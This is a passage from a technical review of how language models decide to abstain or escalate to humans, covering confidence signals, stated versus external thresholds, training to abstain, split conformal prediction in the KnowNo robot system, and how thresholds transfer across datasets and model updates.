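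These are small models by current standards. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

### Larger models respond, but inexactly

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied larger models on four-option factual questions. They first asked the questions with no option to abstain, then read and temperature-scaled the option-token probabilities. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, mostly those where its earlier probability had been low. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% on all questions.

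Researchers tested whether confidence causes abstention by changing the confidence of Gemma 3 27B. They computed the difference between the model's average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model processed new questions. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

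So these models do use something like confidence when they decide whether to answer. The researchers then stated thresholds from 0% to 100% in the prompt, and GPT-4o abstained more as the number rose. In their fitted model, the threshold at which GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain is roughly

$$T_{50} = 1.80 \times \text{confidence} - 97.6,$$

with both quantities in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have $T_{50}$ equal to its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's value is about 46%, so it often withholds answers that the instruction tells it to give. To make it as likely as not to abstain at 70% confidence, a company would have to state a threshold of about 28%. Even then the cut-off would be very soft, since the chance of abstaining rises from 20% to 80% only over a span of about 86 points in the stated threshold.

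The formula does not carry over to other models. The weight on confidence was 1.80 for GPT-4o, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

Gemma does not appear to have more information about its own mistakes than its option-token probabilities show, which weakens one argument for leaving the decision to the model. The researchers found about as much information about correctness in its activations just before it answered as in those probabilities, and none that helped predict abstention beyond the model's measured confidence. Stated confidence again ranked answers less well than the option-token probability, but it separately helped predict abstention in all four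 models. The models' own decisions to abstain therefore seem to depend partly on the weaker signal.

### Stating the costs, and training on them

A prompt can give the model the costs and leave it to work out the threshold. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested this on hotel cancellations, loan approvals, film preferences and toxic comments on Wikipedia. Each prompt included a statistic that implied how accurate the prediction would be, such as a 91% approval rate among applicants with a high credit score. The model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

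Before mentioning any costs, the researchers measured the stated accuracy at which each of eight models escalated half of its cases. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, and 56% and 81% for two sizes of Qwen3.5. Llama 3.3 70B tended to escalate even when the stated accuracy was close to 100%. If a company switches between these models without setting its own threshold, its review queue could grow or shrink severalfold.

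The researchers then told two of the models that an error is four times as bad as a review, so the right threshold was 75%. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

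Supervised training did far better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on example replies that copy the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the relative cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of a review. The trained model made the right choice in nearly 100% of cases, including on film preferences, which were not in its training data.

When the researchers removed the accuracy statistic from the prompt, the figure fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when an error counted four times as much as a review. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but used a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. So the training taught the model to apply Chow's rule, which takes one line of code, but not to estimate its own chance of being right.

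Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on the harder task of following a threshold without a supplied probability, using thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 in the training prompts. Afterwards the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3. A version trained on four thresholds did answer steadily fewer questions as the threshold rose. But both versions are hard to recommend for oversight, because adding an unrelated request for a reply of a few words raised the share of questions answered at 0.75 from 5% or less to about 93%.

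### Applying the threshold outside the model

Moon compared the stated threshold with an external one. With the external threshold, the model had to answer every question. The software then read Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) for that answer, averaged over both orders of the two options. Isotonic regression on labelled questions converted this average into an estimated probability that the answer was right, and the software kept the answer if the estimate exceeded $t$.

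With an external threshold, raising $t$ never increases the number of questions answered, because any estimate above 0.9 is also above 0.5. The table compares this threshold with the prompt that had the "I abstain" line. The gain is the score above that of always abstaining, which equals the share of questions answered multiplied by $(\text{accuracy} - t)$.

| Threshold | Answered: stated | Answered: external | Accuracy: stated | Accuracy: external | Gain: stated | Gain: external |
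|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

At 0.5, the external threshold did better on all 12 checkpoints. At 0.75, the average difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and at 0.9 both methods were close to always abstaining. When Moon used P(True) to keep only as many answers as the model had given by itself, accuracy did not clearly differ. The advantage at 0.5 therefore seems to come from answering a more sensible number of questions rather than from better choosing which ones to answer.

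Raw P(True) needs to be recalibrated before a threshold is applied to it. In a separate test on OLMo 3 7B at a threshold of 0.75, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 3 and an abstention scored 0. Raw P(True) averaged −0.887 points per question. Recalibrating with 100 labelled questions raised the average to −0.042, with 200 to +0.023, and with all 2,540 to +0.036. A few hundred labels seem to be enough, though 100 may be too few.

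Training a model to abstain may still have some advantage over an external threshold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separated two ways in which such training can lower the error rate. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a method withholds 30 answers, of which 24 are wrong. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, or 23%. If the training also corrects 7 more answers than it spoils, 9 errors remain, or 13%. In general, if $r_0$ is the original error rate and $c$ the share of questions answered, the new error rate is

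$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}},$$

where $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld answers that were originally wrong (24/30 in the example) and $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number given (7/70).

They compared a method called TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning to teach both answering and abstaining, with external thresholds on the untrained model. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of the answers TruthRL withheld would have been wrong. An external threshold on semantic entropy reached 84.6%, but one on average token probability reached only 59.5%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers. (The models wrote free-text answers after reasoning, so these were not option-token probabilities.)

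The researchers therefore trained the models only to answer correctly, then used an external classifier to decide which answers to withhold. When both methods answered the same share of questions, this one had an average error rate of 26.0%, compared with 27.4% for TruthRL. The difference is small, and TruthRL did better in 10 of 27 comparisons, but the external threshold is much easier to adjust. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining usually changed the share of questions it answered by less than 5 percentage points.

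*LoMASA* (2026) describes an external threshold in a sales assistant that prepares quotes. The software sets thresholds on calibrated option-token probabilities to meet a target error rate, and passes uncertain cases to a slower model and finally to a human.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold with a guarantee, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. It does not give one answer and a confidence. It gives a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate, say 90% of the time. The procedure uses a small calibration set of cases with known answers, which must be separate from the model's training data:

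1. For each calibration case, read the option-token probability of the right option, whether or not the model chose it. Subtract it from 1 to get a score, so a high score means the model gave the right option little probability.
2. Sort the $N$ scores. For an allowed failure rate $\varepsilon$, take the score in position $(N+1)(1-\varepsilon)$, counting from the smallest and rounding up. Call it $\hat q$.
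3. For each new case, keep every option whose probability is at least $1-\hat q$.
4. If exactly one option survives, act on it. Otherwise, ask a person.

Suppose there are 19 calibration cases and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The position is $20 \times 0.9 = 18$, so $\hat q$ is the second-largest score. If the two lowest probabilities the model gave to a correct option were 0.08 and 0.22, then $\hat q$ is 0.78 and the cut is at 0.22. For a new case with probabilities of 0.81, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.01, only option A reaches the cut, so the software acts. For a case with 0.70, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, both A and B reach it, so the software asks.

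If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are ranked together. It therefore has an 18/20 chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the right option survives the cut. This holds even if the probabilities are inaccurate, but the right option then often has a low probability, so the cut falls, more options survive, and the software refers more cases to a human.

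With two options and a cutoff of 0.22, both stay in the prediction set whenever the larger probability is at most 0.78. If the only decision is whether to flag a question, conformal prediction is therefore just a way to choose an ordinary confidence threshold.

### KnowNo, a robot that asks

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied this to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In their example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one on it. In their system, KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E for "an option not listed here". The model then receives all five as a multiple-choice question, and the software reads the probability of each letter. If the options for both bowls are above the threshold, the robot asks the person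 to choose.

The calibration sets had 400 examples. Labelling them took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for tasks with several steps.

In an office kitchen, the researchers set a target success rate of 85%. Google's PaLM 2-L chose the right plan in 62% of trials without help and in 87% with KnowNo, which asked a person in 67% of trials. A simpler rule that took the model's probabilities at face value had to ask in 81% of trials to reach the same success rate. In a test without the physical robot, GPT-3.5 also reached 87%, but it asked for help 86% of the time. It was biased towards the letters D and E and against A and B. The guarantee held despite this bias, but the person helping had to answer more questions.

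Tasks with several steps need a change to the method. If the method keeps the right option 90% of the time at each step, it may keep the right option at all three steps of a task only 73% of the time. The robot's earlier actions also affect the choices it faces later, so the steps are not independent samples. Ren and colleagues treat the whole sequence as one case and use the lowest probability given to the right option at any step. If that option passes the threshold, the right options at all the other steps do too. When a robot sorted toy food using this method with a target of 75%, it chose the right plan in 76% of trials but needed help at least once in 92%.

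### What the guarantee covers

The basic guarantee is an average over both the new case and the random choice of calibration cases, so an unlucky calibration set can give a lower success rate. Ren and colleagues use a stricter version, in which there is a 99% probability of drawing a calibration set that gives a success rate of at least $1-\varepsilon$ on new tasks. Guaranteeing 85% success in this sense with 400 calibration examples requires calibrating for about 89%.

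This covers how often the robot and the person together settle on the right plan, and it depends on the person choosing correctly whenever the robot asks. Task success also requires the robot to detect the objects and carry out the plan, which is why it was only 76% in the kitchen.

The guarantee also does not limit the error rate on the cases the software handles alone. Terven and colleagues make the same distinction for question answering, between the chance of releasing a wrong answer and the error rate among released answers. Suppose a company applies a 90% guarantee to 1,000 posts, and 600 go to reviewers because both "flag" and "do not flag" survive. Those 600 sets always contain the right option, so all 100 permitted failures can fall on the 400 posts the software handles alone, an error rate of 25%. With more options, the failures can be spread more evenly. *Conformal Prediction with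 Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023) found that single-option sets contained the right answer close to 90% of the time in most subjects. A moderation team would do better to bound the error rate on the accepted cases directly, as Jung and colleagues did for judge models.

Finally, the calibration cases and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The proof relies on this to treat all 20 ranks as equally likely. If the new posts are harder, right options will tend to have lower probabilities, their scores will concentrate in the top ranks, and the failure rate will no longer have a guaranteed limit. Adding more calibration cases of the old kind will not fix this.

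### Moving a threshold to other questions

Thresholds hold up well when the new questions are drawn at random from the same pool as the questions used to set them. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) used half of a test set to set thresholds that would make a model abstain at a target rate. On the other half, the actual abstention rate differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

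The external threshold is less reliable when the questions change. Moon fitted the recalibration of P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA. At a threshold of 0.75, the software kept 29% of the answers. Its score implies that only about half of these were right, although each should have had at least a 75% chance of being right. The external threshold did clearly worse than both the "I abstain" prompt and always abstaining. When the recalibration was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious and kept only 11% of answers at 0.75, though at 0.5 it still did much better than the prompt.

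Isotonic regression never reverses the order of the answers, so only the cut-off moves in such a transfer. A team with a fixed review budget would keep the same queue but would not notice that more of the accepted answers were now wrong.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) also found a threshold that became too strict. When the researchers set it on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam benchmark, and moved it to school science questions, Qwen and Gemma models answered none of them. Fixing this required labelled examples of the new questions.

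Some thresholds transfer better. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds set on one collection of long factual texts kept the error rate roughly on target in another. *SIEVES* (2026) applied one threshold unchanged to five new sets of questions about images. The confidence scores often remained useful, but the researchers do not claim that the threshold controlled the error rate.

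A rule can also meet its error target on average but miss it in individual runs. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested abstention rules with a 10% error target in nine environments that differed from the calibration data. The average error rate was about 5% to 6%, but 3 to 6 of 27 runs exceeded the target, depending on the rule and the model. The researchers suspect that a single threshold on the highest probability does not carry over between tasks with very different numbers of options. With two options, the highest probability is always at least 0.5, but with ten, 0.5 indicates a strong preference.

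### When there are 729 options

The agent study *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (Paul, July 2026) used a small learned controller to choose a language model's setup for each task from 729 combinations of settings, including prompt style, memory and how often the model checked its work. Paul tested whether the probability of the chosen combination could be used to decide when to ask a human. This probability came from the controller rather than the language model's option tokens, but the escalation rule was the same.

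Over 240 tasks, the agent's average confidence was 0.0014, but it succeeded about 61% of the time. The expected calibration error was 0.607, almost exactly the gap between the two. The controller had not been trained enough to give any combination a much higher probability than the others, so each had a probability near 1/729, or 0.0014. Any ordinary threshold would have sent every task to a human.

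The probability also measured how strongly the controller preferred one setup to 728 others, not how likely that setup was to work. Many of the others might have worked equally well. Paul suggests recalibrating the probability, or using the gap between the estimated values of the two best setups, but tested neither. Recalibration would help with escalation only if small differences between the probabilities predicted success, which the study does not establish.

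### What to measure again after a change

A new version of a model can need a new temperature even if its accuracy is unchanged. Between supervised and preference training, the best temperature for lettered questions rose in all four of Moon's model families, for instance from 2.19 to 3.57 in OLMo 3, while accuracy and AUROC barely changed. A company that kept the old temperature would accept too many answers, and an accuracy test would not reveal why. But when Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for accuracy, its own confidence signals often became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A classifier refitted to the new version's activations held up much better. After a model update, a team should therefore refit the temperature, check AUROC and repeat the test for order bias.

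A new prompt can change which tokens the model is likely to produce. In one Tulu 3 checkpoint, the two option letters held at least 89% of the probability when Moon asked whether an answer was correct, but only 39% when the question was whether the model knew the answer. A team can check this total, the letter mass, without labels and within minutes of editing a prompt. Labels are still needed to set the temperature and threshold, and whenever the number of options changes.

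A change in the mix of cases is harder to notice because nobody edits anything. A sudden change in the share of cases that the software escalates is a useful warning sign, but that share can stay the same while confident errors increase. To find those errors, a team has to label a random sample of accepted cases. If a sample of 59 contains no errors, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate among accepted cases is below 5%. One error in the sample raises that limit to about 8%.
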